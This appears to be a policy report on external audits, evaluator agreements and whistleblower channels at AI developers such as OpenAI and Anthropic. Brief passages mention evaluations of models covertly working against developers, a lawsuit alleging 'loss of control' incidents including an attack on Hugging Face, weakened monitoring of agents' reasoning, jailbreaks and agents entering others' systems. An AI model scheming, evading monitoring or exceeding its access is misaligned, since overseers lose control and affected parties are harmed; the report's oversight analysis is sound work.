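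Anthropic's later agreement with METR is much stronger. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch. Anthropic also gave up the right to block publication, as METR had asked in the spring.

METR was then the only evaluator on the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators on the middle tier receive less information but can also publish without approval. Those on the bottom tier, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Readers of any future report by one of these evaluators will need to know the evaluator's tier, since all three kinds could fairly call themselves external.

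OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine:

- **Apollo Research:** whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- **METR:** alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model improves by trial and reward.
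- **Transluce:** what OpenAI's own alignment evaluations miss.
- **Goodfire:** the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, though OpenAI says it will also publish the findings.

Goodfire's work seems closest to what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation, because it mainly helps OpenAI to run its own checks.

Apollo has published its terms, which thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They differ from METR's terms at Anthropic in several ways.

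| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six researchers | Six people for four months |
| Access | Close to an employee's | What the particular evaluation needs, such as selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about whether models subvert their developers' intentions |
| What the developer can remove | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not findings that are merely unfavourable |
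| What staff say | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

The rule about staff could greatly affect what Apollo can report. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitoring system for a weekend. If the system's logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If the logs are missing and OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from published rumours, but it also gives the company a say over whether Apollo can report facts for which an employee's word is the only evidence.

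thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, because access that depends on each evaluation's needs is not an employee's access. That seems right on the published terms. An employee can come across a problem that nobody was looking for, while an evaluator with a list of approved materials will mostly find problems in the approved materials. OpenAI calls this a first phase and has said that longer-term embedded engagements will follow. If Apollo's four months began when it signed, they will end in March 2027.

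Evaluators also depend on staff being willing to talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an evaluator arriving a month later would have found it harder to persuade staff that it was safe to speak frankly.

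### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and SpaceXAI, the developer formerly called xAI, signed an accord at the White House. They pledged to monitor what their AI systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions. They also pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary and left open who would pay the assessors, what they would see and who they would report to.

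The words "auditor or evaluator" are broad. An auditor, as the Illinois law uses the term, would check whether a company meets its obligations, while an evaluator might only test a model. OpenAI presents its four November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord, but none of the four assessments, as OpenAI describes them, covers compliance with its framework as a whole. The accord sets no penalty, so a company that appointed nobody would mainly face embarrassment.

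Researchers also doubt how much model tests can show. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to draw conclusions from test results about situations other than the ones tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford University, said that evaluations become less accurate as AI systems become more complex. These doubts concern predictions of how a model will behave. Checking whether a safety committee met before a release is simpler, so immature evaluation science is a poor reason to delay compliance reviews.

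### What state and European laws require

Illinois is the only state whose law on frontier AI requires an outside audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. The audit requirement applies to a "large frontier developer", which the law firm Cooley (2026) describes as one that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million.

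From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, such a developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit it. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the act's obligations and assesses its internal controls for meeting them. One of those obligations is to follow its own published framework (DLA Piper, 2026). The audit should therefore include a compliance review in the sense used here, but it need not establish that the framework is good enough to limit the risk.

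The duty to publish and implement a framework begins on the same day as the audit duty, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Auditors therefore cannot test how the controls worked over a full year under the act until 2029. Developers must also publish any material change to the framework within 30 days and justify it. If they comply, auditors will find it easier to deal with the kind of unannounced revision that Zhu found in nine cases.

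The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report, which also go to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The public would see more of an AI audit than of most factory audits. The act also sets rules for the auditor's access and for record-keeping, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

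The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did under the system that produced false readings. A ban on financial interests would stop an auditor from owning the developer's shares, but the auditor would presumably still want to be hired again. Publication may help, because other experts can criticise a lenient report. But they can't repeat the interviews behind it, and none of the published summaries of the act mentions back-checks.

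Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest to which the duty applies, $1 million is 0.2 percent of revenue. Brundage and colleagues expect a moderately thorough audit to cost about the same amount, so a developer that cared only about money might see little difference between paying for the audit and paying a first fine. Bad publicity and the attorney general's attention are probably stronger incentives than the fine.

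California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on disclosure. Neither requires independent annual audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). California, New York and Illinois all require developers to publish a framework and comply with it, publish transparency reports, and send officials their assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of serious incidents. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

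SB 53 protects some whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A clause containing "as appropriate" would be hard to enforce for the same reason it is hard to audit. Without a required audit, the state has to learn of violations from the developer, its staff or a visible incident.

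In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He alleged that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro. No court has yet tested these allegations. But a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that it never showed to an invited reviewer, so the case may reveal more about OpenAI's internal decisions than the six-day investigation could.

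One California bill, AB 1405, proposed a registry of AI auditors, and another, SB 813, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI systems. A registry could help developers find auditors and help the public complain about bad ones, but it would not require any developer to hire an auditor.

In the European Union, a regulator does the first outside check. Stelling and colleagues explain that a developer can show it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give the EU AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The office can then judge whether the framework is adequate, which the Illinois audit largely does not cover.

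### Federal proposals to override state audits

A federal law could block the Illinois audits before they begin. News emerged in autumn 2026 that Anthropic had privately circulated a draft federal bill that would stop states from requiring developers to publish safety plans, undergo independent evaluations or report incidents. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that the bill would undo most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York.

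DLA Piper finds the three state laws very similar in scope and substance, apart from Illinois's audit requirement. That requirement does not contradict the other two laws, and a developer could satisfy all three by meeting the strictest. The usual argument for a single federal law, that companies should not have to follow different rules in every state, therefore has limited force here.

The draft would also let the federal government halt the training of a dangerous model, but only if the Commerce Secretary convinced a federal court in Washington that the risk was imminent. An order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin accepts that Anthropic has reason to fear giving wide powers to an administration that has been hostile to it, but he thinks this is a reason to leave power with the states, or at least to let state attorneys general go to the same court. His objection is mainly about who can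 stop a developer, but it also applies to audits. If only one federal official can act on evidence of danger, and no state can require anyone to collect that evidence, the official may never receive it.

After the criticism, Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the proposal better, and the company promised to rewrite the part that overrides state law. According to Wiblin, Anthropic has said that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate the existence of "kill switches" for shutting a model down. The power to set standards may not include the power to make developers hire evaluators. Unless the new text preserves the power to require hiring, Illinois could have detailed rules for auditors without any developer being required to use one.

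## Staff reporting channels at AI developers

An outside auditor may visit an AI developer once a year, but staff are there when the company skips a test or rushes a release. How much the auditor can find therefore depends partly on whether staff can report what they see, and on how the company has treated people who reported before.

Published policies on staff reporting channels are recent. In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary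 whistleblower laws didn't help them because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

OpenAI published its staff reporting policy in October 2024, before any other leading AI developer. In January 2026, it replaced the three-page original with a 13-page version (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic published a policy in December 2025, but it covers only breaches of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

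### The policies at OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises staff at AI companies, described the main terms of Anthropic's policy in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The table compares these terms with OpenAI's.

| | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else providing services | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners and evaluation organisations |
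| Subjects | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Anonymity | Yes, through the company's Integrity Line | Yes, through NAVEX |
| Recipient | Misconduct: a manager, Compliance, Legal, HR or other listed teams. Safety concerns: normal business channels, or Compliance | The Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Deadlines | Misconduct: acknowledgement within two business days, update within 30 days. Safety concerns: none | AIWI mentions none |
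| Escalation | Compliance may take a safety concern to senior leaders, the internal Safety Advisory Group or a board committee | A report about the officer goes to Anthropic's president |
| Appeal | None | AIWI mentions none |

The main text of OpenAI's policy doesn't mention former employees. An appendix for the European Union adds them, along with job applicants, suppliers and shareholders. A researcher who resigns over a skipped test therefore has a weaker claim to use the policy in San Francisco than in an EU country where the appendix applies. OpenAI also asks contractors to report concerns to their own employer first, unless the matter is an emergency or involves OpenAI's employees.

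The two policies differ most in the subjects they cover. OpenAI's examples of safety concerns include noncompliance with its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, as well as new risks and gaps in how it launches products, so staff can report a danger even if nobody broke a rule. Under Anthropic's policy, staff must suspect a breach of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which has changed a good deal since. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July.

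If Anthropic softens a promise, its staff also lose grounds for reporting a breach. Under the 2025 framework, an employee could have reported a missed yearly compliance review. A breach of the newer promise to "work towards a practice of" external review would be much harder to report. Anthropic said that other policies, not yet public in December 2025, covered other kinds of misconduct. The company's *voluntary commitments* page now lists a whistleblowing and anti-retaliation policy for employees.

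Anthropic's choice of recipient may create a conflict of interest. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan when AIWI wrote, is responsible for the framework, so a report that the company has broken it may well concern one of his decisions. Sending reports about the officer to the president is a sensible exception, but it works only if someone other than the officer sorts the reports first. A report that implicated both would need a third recipient.

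### What an outsider can reach

OpenAI prints the web address of its Integrity Line in the policy, so an assessor can try the first steps of the procedure for testing hotlines without asking permission. One link in the policy appears to be an internal network shortcut that an outsider could not open. OpenAI introduced the line in April 2024 and describes it as available 24 hours a day (OpenAI, 2026). An assessor could also check that availability.

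Anthropic's provider, NAVEX, runs hotlines for many companies, so a tester needs Anthropic's own page or phone number. If a company leaves these out of the public copy of its policy, an assessor can search the provider's website, as Soltes did, but may otherwise need the company's help. Staff may still find the address on an internal page, but the omission would prevent outsiders from checking the channel and could leave a research partner with the right to report but no way to do so.

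Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had yet to publish their staff reporting policies in January 2026, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). A month earlier, AIWI had more cautiously described the policies as unpublished or published only in fragments. AIWI considers these companies unlikely to have stronger systems than OpenAI. That may be right, but publication is weak evidence of quality, because a company could keep a good policy private, or publish one and neglect its reporting hotline. OpenAI first published its policy under pressure.

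### How OpenAI handles a safety concern

When someone reports misconduct, OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator. The investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and decides whether anyone broke a law or a policy, then discusses the findings with teams such as HR and agrees the outcome with a manager. OpenAI promises to tell the person who made the report when the matter is resolved.

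At OpenAI, a safety concern goes to the Compliance team. The team consults experts on the subject to find out whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. If so, Compliance can conclude that the concern is about a business or policy decision and close the matter. OpenAI states that this process is "not considered a formal investigation".

There is a reasonable case for treating safety concerns differently. Suppose an engineer thinks a model is too good at hacking to release, and a safety committee that has seen the same test results disagrees. The Compliance team is poorly placed to overrule either of them. The team may help most by making sure the committee has heard the engineer's argument.

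But many safety concerns also depend on facts. If the engineer reports that the committee never saw the results, someone has to establish who received them and when. OpenAI's review is meant to identify such cases, since a committee without the results didn't have enough information. Yet the policy sets no deadline for the review and doesn't require anyone to collect documents or interview witnesses.

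It can also be hard to tell which of the two procedures applies. OpenAI lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, but an *intentional* violation of its safety policies as misconduct. Suppose a team releases a model without a required test. If the team skipped the test on purpose, the person who reports it is due an acknowledgement, an investigation and an update within 30 days. If the team forgot, none of these is guaranteed. The person reporting often won't know whether the omission was intentional, and someone has to choose the procedure before anyone has found out.

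In some cases, OpenAI may contact the person who made the report 30 to 45 days after the case closes to ask about retaliation. The examples it gives are cases of retaliation, discrimination, harassment and hostile workplaces, so it is unclear whether the company would check on an engineer who questioned a release. A single check at that point would also miss retaliation that takes longer to appear.

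Someone at OpenAI who thinks Compliance wrongly closed a concern has no right to appeal and no direct route to the board's Safety and Security Committee. But OpenAI lets staff report to an outside authority, such as a regulator or Congress, without telling the company first.

### What the published assessments measure

AIWI reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy, made 13 recommendations, then checked the 2026 version against them. It found that OpenAI had at least partly met eight, including three of the five it considered critical.

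The count includes both full and partial improvements. AIWI describes two of the three critical improvements as only partial. OpenAI gave its Compliance team a larger role, which reduces the Legal team's conflict of interest, but did not explain how independent Compliance is. It also made safety concerns a separate category, but it is unclear whether the experts who review them come from inside or outside the company.

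The third improvement was to set deadlines. AIWI credits OpenAI with acknowledging reports within two business days and giving an update within 30, but doesn't mention that these deadlines appear only in the procedure for misconduct. The score therefore greatly overstates the improvement for the safety concerns that matter most here.

AIWI also found that the policy leaves several older problems unsolved:

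- It doesn't establish that staff could enforce the promise of no retaliation in court, beyond the rights they already have by law.
- It requires a person's consent before revealing their identity only in the EU appendix.
- It provides no measures of how well the system works, and no regular reports on its use to the board, staff or public.

AIWI had shared its criticisms with OpenAI before the revision, but OpenAI said it was already rewriting the policy, so the criticisms may not have prompted the changes. AIWI called its assessment preliminary. Like other desk-based benchmarks, the assessment relied only on the document, so it can't show whether OpenAI follows its policy.

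The Future of Life Institute's index, described in the previous section, has a similar limitation. AIWI used the index to compare policies with the internal practices that companies reported. Companies' answers can reveal things that a policy omits, such as whether staff receive training, but they are still first-party claims. Both AIWI and the institute can score a company without sending a report through its hotline.

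AIWI advises staff to consult a lawyer before raising a serious concern internally. It cites a finding that 95 percent of the retaliation cases the Securities and Exchange Commission documented involved people who had first reported inside their company. Most whistleblowers start inside their company, as 75 percent did in successful cases at the commission in 2021, so a high percentage is to be expected.

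The two figures come from different groups of people. If they described the same 100 people, the 75 who reported internally first would have suffered 95 percent of the retaliation, and their risk per person would be about six times that of the other 25. The true ratio could be quite different. A company also can't punish someone for going to a regulator if it doesn't know they did, which would explain part of the gap. The advice to see a lawyer is sound whatever the ratio, because someone who has reported under their own name can't become anonymous again.

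### California's rules for staff reports

SB 53 protects "covered employees", whom AIWI describes as those responsible for addressing critical safety risks. An accountant who learns that a team skipped a safety test may not be covered. OpenAI lets all staff use its anonymous channel, which AIWI takes as a sign that the company treats everyone as covered.

The table sets out the act's duties as AIWI describes them, what OpenAI's policy promises, and the evidence an assessor could ask for.

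| Duty under SB 53 | OpenAI's published promise | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|
| Provide an anonymous reporting channel | The Integrity Line | The results of a test report |
| Protect staff from retaliation | A ban on retaliation | Later pay, duties and employment of people who reported |
| Let staff report to authorities | Reports allowed without notice, including to the California attorney general's hotline | Employment, confidentiality and severance agreements |
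| Update the person who reported every month during an investigation | One update within 30 days, for misconduct, and a message at the end | Dated messages to that person |
| Report to officers and directors every quarter | None | Board papers |
| Give staff notice of their rights under the act | None | The notice, and records of who received it |
| Handle allegations against senior leaders separately | None | Routing rules, and records of who opened the files |

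Omitting these promises from its policy doesn't put OpenAI in breach, as AIWI acknowledges, because the company may do all these things anyway. But staff can't rely on a procedure they don't know about. If an investigation took six months, the act would require about six updates, while an employee who had read only OpenAI's policy might think they were due only one message, after 30 days.

The duty to send monthly updates also means that an anonymous channel must let the company contact the person who made the report, which a simple drop box can't do. OpenAI's Integrity Line lets the company and that person exchange messages without revealing the person's identity. An assessor can check this by sending a question through the line after the first reply and recording whether anyone answers.

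### Protection under federal and European law

The US Supreme Court ruled in a case involving the company Digital Realty that the anti-retaliation rules of the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal financial reform law, don't protect people who report only inside their company. They must also have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to AIWI, existing whistleblower laws may not cover some safety concerns at all, especially outside California.

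The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill part of this gap. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect AI companies' current and former employees and contractors when they report security weaknesses that might let someone steal AI technology, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Protecting this last kind of report would help with the problem raised in the 2024 open letter, because the danger need not be illegal.

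Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, a procedure that a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won control of both chambers in that month's midterm elections and will take over in January. If the present Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends, someone will have to reintroduce it. The bill has support from both parties, so it could survive the change of control. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to broaden the proposals before passing them.

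In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive sets a deadline for answering staff reports, but only those about breaches of EU law that it covers. The EU appendix to OpenAI's policy refers to legal timeframes but does not state the seven-day and three-month limits. It does explain that the law may protect someone who goes to the press if, for example, they have already reported to the company or an authority and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe the public faces an imminent danger.

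The EU AI Office opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025, through which people can anonymously report suspected breaches of the AI Act. This gives staff a route that their employer doesn't control. An assessor can check that the tool's page loads, but would need the AI Office's agreement, not the developer's, to test the tool with a seeded report.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. The fullest account of the events before the dismissals is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

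During the summer, Balesni had argued inside OpenAI for an industry agreement not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, had drafted a similar proposal. Balesni said he shared his with Greenblatt after removing company secrets, and that OpenAI had authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about it. METR had hired Greenblatt for its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for that investigation.

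On 1 September, the technology news site The Information published claims about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI began investigating the leak within weeks. Its security team called in the three researchers, among other staff, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had set their chats with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal to delete automatically. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

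OpenAI says that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. On 9 October, its research leaders said that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described. In the same statement, which Financial Express printed in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They did not describe the breach, and said that they generally keep employment matters private.

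The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company and never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. They also say they were told different things, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*.

| | Reason the researcher reports being given | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
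| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, with an implied accusation of leaking | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and she reported opening the email within minutes |

OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access itself. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

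Korbak believes that OpenAI dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. His post, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), gives no direct evidence of the company's motive. Balesni says OpenAI dismissed all three researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

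In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi notes that many outside commentators sided with the researchers because of OpenAI's record. A company's past conduct is a fair reason for suspicion but doesn't establish what happened here. The public evidence doesn't settle whether the firings were retaliation. OpenAI has published neither its findings nor the rule it says each person broke, and the researchers can't prove a motive from a conversation with no written record.

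#### How the policy applies

OpenAI's own policy made such a dispute likely. The policy prohibits retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, but its examples of misconduct include unauthorised disclosure to third parties and unauthorised use of alternative communication channels. An employee who discussed a real danger with an outside expert on Signal might therefore expect protection for raising the concern but still be disciplined for how they raised it.

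The outside authorities that staff may report to are government bodies and legislatures, which doesn't include METR or Redwood. However, OpenAI had invited METR to investigate, and Korbak's work plainly involved some contact. The policy doesn't explain what staff may tell an invited assessor or which channels they may use. Korbak wants companies to write such rules. OpenAI could then enforce rules that staff had seen, and staff could protect themselves by showing that they had followed them.

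An assessor with access to the files could narrow the dispute considerably. The useful evidence would include:

- the date and stated purpose of the leak investigation, compared with the dates on which the three had raised concerns
- the investigators' findings on each person, and the rule that each had broken
- the permission that Balesni says he received to talk to Greenblatt
- what happened to the other staff whom the security team questioned, and to anyone else who used Signal for work.

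The last item would allow a comparison between critics and other people who used disappearing messages. If OpenAI dismissed the critics but only warned the others, retaliation would be a more likely explanation. If it treated everyone alike, the company's account would be stronger.

In a letter dated 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI for some of this information, including what the three had shared and with whom. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

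Understanding AI points out that a company that had retaliated would have strong reasons to deny it, so OpenAI's denial does little to reassure its current employees. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to raise safety concerns, but the fears of a few colleagues don't show how the whole workforce feels. A survey could measure that.

Sayidali and colleagues describe another disputed dismissal at OpenAI. In January 2026, a senior safety executive lost her job within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Two disputes in a year are a good reason to test how the company handles reports, though they don't prove a pattern.

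### A test with the developer's consent

An assessor could combine seeded reports, case tracing and a staff survey. Seeded reports test how staff handle a new report under controlled conditions, and case tracing shows how they handled real ones. The survey also reaches people who never reported anything.

The first decision is who should consent to testing the reporting channel with seeded reports. At OpenAI, the Compliance team runs the Integrity Line and reviews the reports, so it should not know about the test in advance. A member of the board's Safety and Security Committee could approve it instead, with one lawyer informed. Both would hold a sealed copy of each seeded report, so that they could prove it was a test if someone began to act on it. They would also agree to end the test before anyone disciplines an employee, delays a release or contacts a regulator over a seeded report.

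#### Seeded reports

Three reports would cover the main weaknesses in the published policies.

| Seeded report | What should happen | What would count as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Someone shared a restricted login | Acknowledgement within two business days, an investigator with no conflict of interest and an update within 30 days | A missed deadline, or an investigator from the same team |
| A required safety test may have finished after the decision to release a model | A request for details, and a recorded reason for treating the report as misconduct or as a safety concern | Closing it as a business decision without asking about the dates |
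| A senior leader told staff to leave a bad result out of a risk report | A file that the leader and the leader's staff can't open, and prompt notice to a board committee | The leader learns of the report from the people handling it |

Test reports should be vague at first, as many real reports are. If they named a particular model and date, the investigator would soon discover that the event never happened. The assessor can learn a good deal from who opens the file, where they send it and what they ask first, and can end the test before interviews begin.

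A test report that makes an invented allegation against a real leader could damage that person's reputation. The leader could agree in advance that such a report might arrive during the next year, without knowing when or what it would allege. At Anthropic, a report naming the Responsible Scaling Officer should go to the president without the officer handling it. At any developer subject to SB 53, the report should also appear in the next quarterly update to directors, unless the test has ended by then.

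The assessor should send one report from a personal phone and another from a company laptop. OpenAI promises that it can't access data that would identify an anonymous user of the Integrity Line. Even if this is true of the line, a company's network may record who visited the page. With the board member's permission, a security engineer outside the Compliance team could then try to trace each report to its sender. If the engineer can trace only the laptop report, the company should tell staff to use their own devices.

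A few seeded reports can't show how often handlers make mistakes. If handlers mishandle one report in five, four seeded reports have a 41 percent chance of exposing no failure. Ten would reduce that to 11 percent but take much more of the reviewers' time. At the median rate for NAVEX's clients in 2016, a developer with 3,000 staff would receive only about 42 real reports a year.

#### Tracing real concerns

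There are so few formal reports that an assessor could trace all of them. But OpenAI encourages staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions first, and the Integrity Line has no record of warnings given in meetings. The assessor would also need to trace concerns found in meeting notes, internal messages and comments on draft safety reports.

Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. An assessor could check when the employees gave the warnings, who received them, whether anyone told the Safety Advisory Group, and what changed as a result. If the report is accurate, the concern reached people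 with the power to act, so a test of the hotline alone would have missed the problem.

#### A staff survey

Staff who have heard about colleagues unlocking their phones may not trust a promise of confidentiality. Survey researchers address this problem with a method called *randomised response*. The assessor asks staff whether they saw a breach of the safety framework in the past year. Each person privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails, so nobody else can tell whether a particular "yes" came from the coin.

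The assessor can still estimate how many staff saw a breach. Suppose 240 of 400 staff answer "yes". About 200 of those answers would come from people who tossed heads. The remaining 40 come from the other 200 people, which suggests that about 20 percent of staff saw a breach. The coin toss makes the estimate less precise. The margin of error in this example is about ten percentage points, compared with about four if the same number of people were asked directly, but frightened staff might not answer a direct question honestly.

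The survey should also ask whether staff can name the reporting channel, whether they would use it for a concern about a senior leader, and whether they know what they may tell an outside assessor. Repeating the survey every year would show whether confidence in the channel falls after a disputed dismissal. The answers would be easier to interpret if several developers asked the same questions, because nobody knows what level of distrust is normal in the industry.

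No AI developer appears to have published a test of this kind. Anthropic's policy comes closest to promising one. It commits the company to monitoring and to "both internal and external reviews" of whether it complies, although AIWI had no details of what these would measure. Anthropic has also informally given METR some information on how much its staff use the reporting channel. AIWI wants companies to publish such figures regularly, including the number of reports, the share that are anonymous and the rate of retaliation. Developers could do this without revealing any single case if they combined categories that contain only a few reports. METR's researchers inside Anthropic may already have enough access to check such figures against the files. Judging by OpenAI's descriptions, none of the four assessments it announced in November covers its reporting channels.

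## Reporting routes for outsiders at AI developers

People outside an AI developer also come across failures. A security researcher may find a way into its systems, a customer may get a dangerous answer from a model, and a government agency may discover that a developer's agent has been reading its files. Most of them can't use the staff channels, so they depend on the routes that developers publish for outsiders. Those routes are much better suited to reporting ordinary software flaws than suspected breaches of a developer's own safety framework.

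### What each route accepts

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, covers technical flaws in the company's websites, apps and other internet-facing systems. Anyone acting in good faith may report a flaw, except people under US sanctions or living in a sanctioned country. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and to do its best to keep the reporter updated.

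The policy excludes adversarial testing of Anthropic's models and problems with the models' output. It gives a separate e-mail address for reporting *jailbreaks* (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and other safety problems. Anthropic asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem but does not say how soon it will reply to reports sent there.

Anthropic's overview of its voluntary commitments, updated in July 2026, lists two more routes, which are informal contact with researchers and bug bounties on the platform HackerOne. The bounties pay people for finding flaws. Some cover Anthropic's classifiers, the filters that detect misuse of its models, so a researcher who gets past one might be paid for a finding that the disclosure policy excludes.

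*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting problems with AI, four of which were forms at the three developers in the table.

| Form | What it accepts | Anonymous reports | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Anthropic, on HackerOne | Security vulnerabilities | Yes | 5 |
| Google, AI vulnerability programme | Security vulnerabilities | No | 8–9 |
| OpenAI, on the bounty platform Bugcrowd | Security vulnerabilities | No | 4 |
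| OpenAI, "Report Content" | Safety incidents | No | 6–9 |

Google defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts reports of only three through this route, and it directs complaints about content to a different one. The comparison does not include promised reply times, and it does not cover Meta or xAI.

An assessor can also start from the contact details that California law requires every frontier developer to publish. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires a developer to publish a report with each new frontier model that includes a way for "a natural person" to communicate with the developer. The act does not require a reply.

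### Concerns without a route

The table sorts some concerns that an outsider might have about Anthropic by the routes in its policy and overview.

| Concern | Route for an outsider | Reply promised |
|---|---|---|
| A security flaw in a website or app | Disclosure form | Acknowledgement within three business days |
| A jailbreak or an unsafe answer | User-safety address, or a bounty for some classifier flaws | None stated for the address |
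| An Anthropic agent has entered someone else's system | None specifically for this | None |
| A suspected breach of the safety framework | None listed | None |
| A supplier's breach of Anthropic's Vendor Code of Conduct | None listed | None |

Outsiders can notice when a developer breaches its framework. An evaluation firm might see a developer release a model before the firm has finished a promised test, or a reader might compare the dates in two published reports. Anthropic has an anonymous channel for reporting violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but the overview describes it as a channel for employees. AIWI had understood the policy to let research partners and evaluation organisations use the channel too, so Anthropic should state whether they can.

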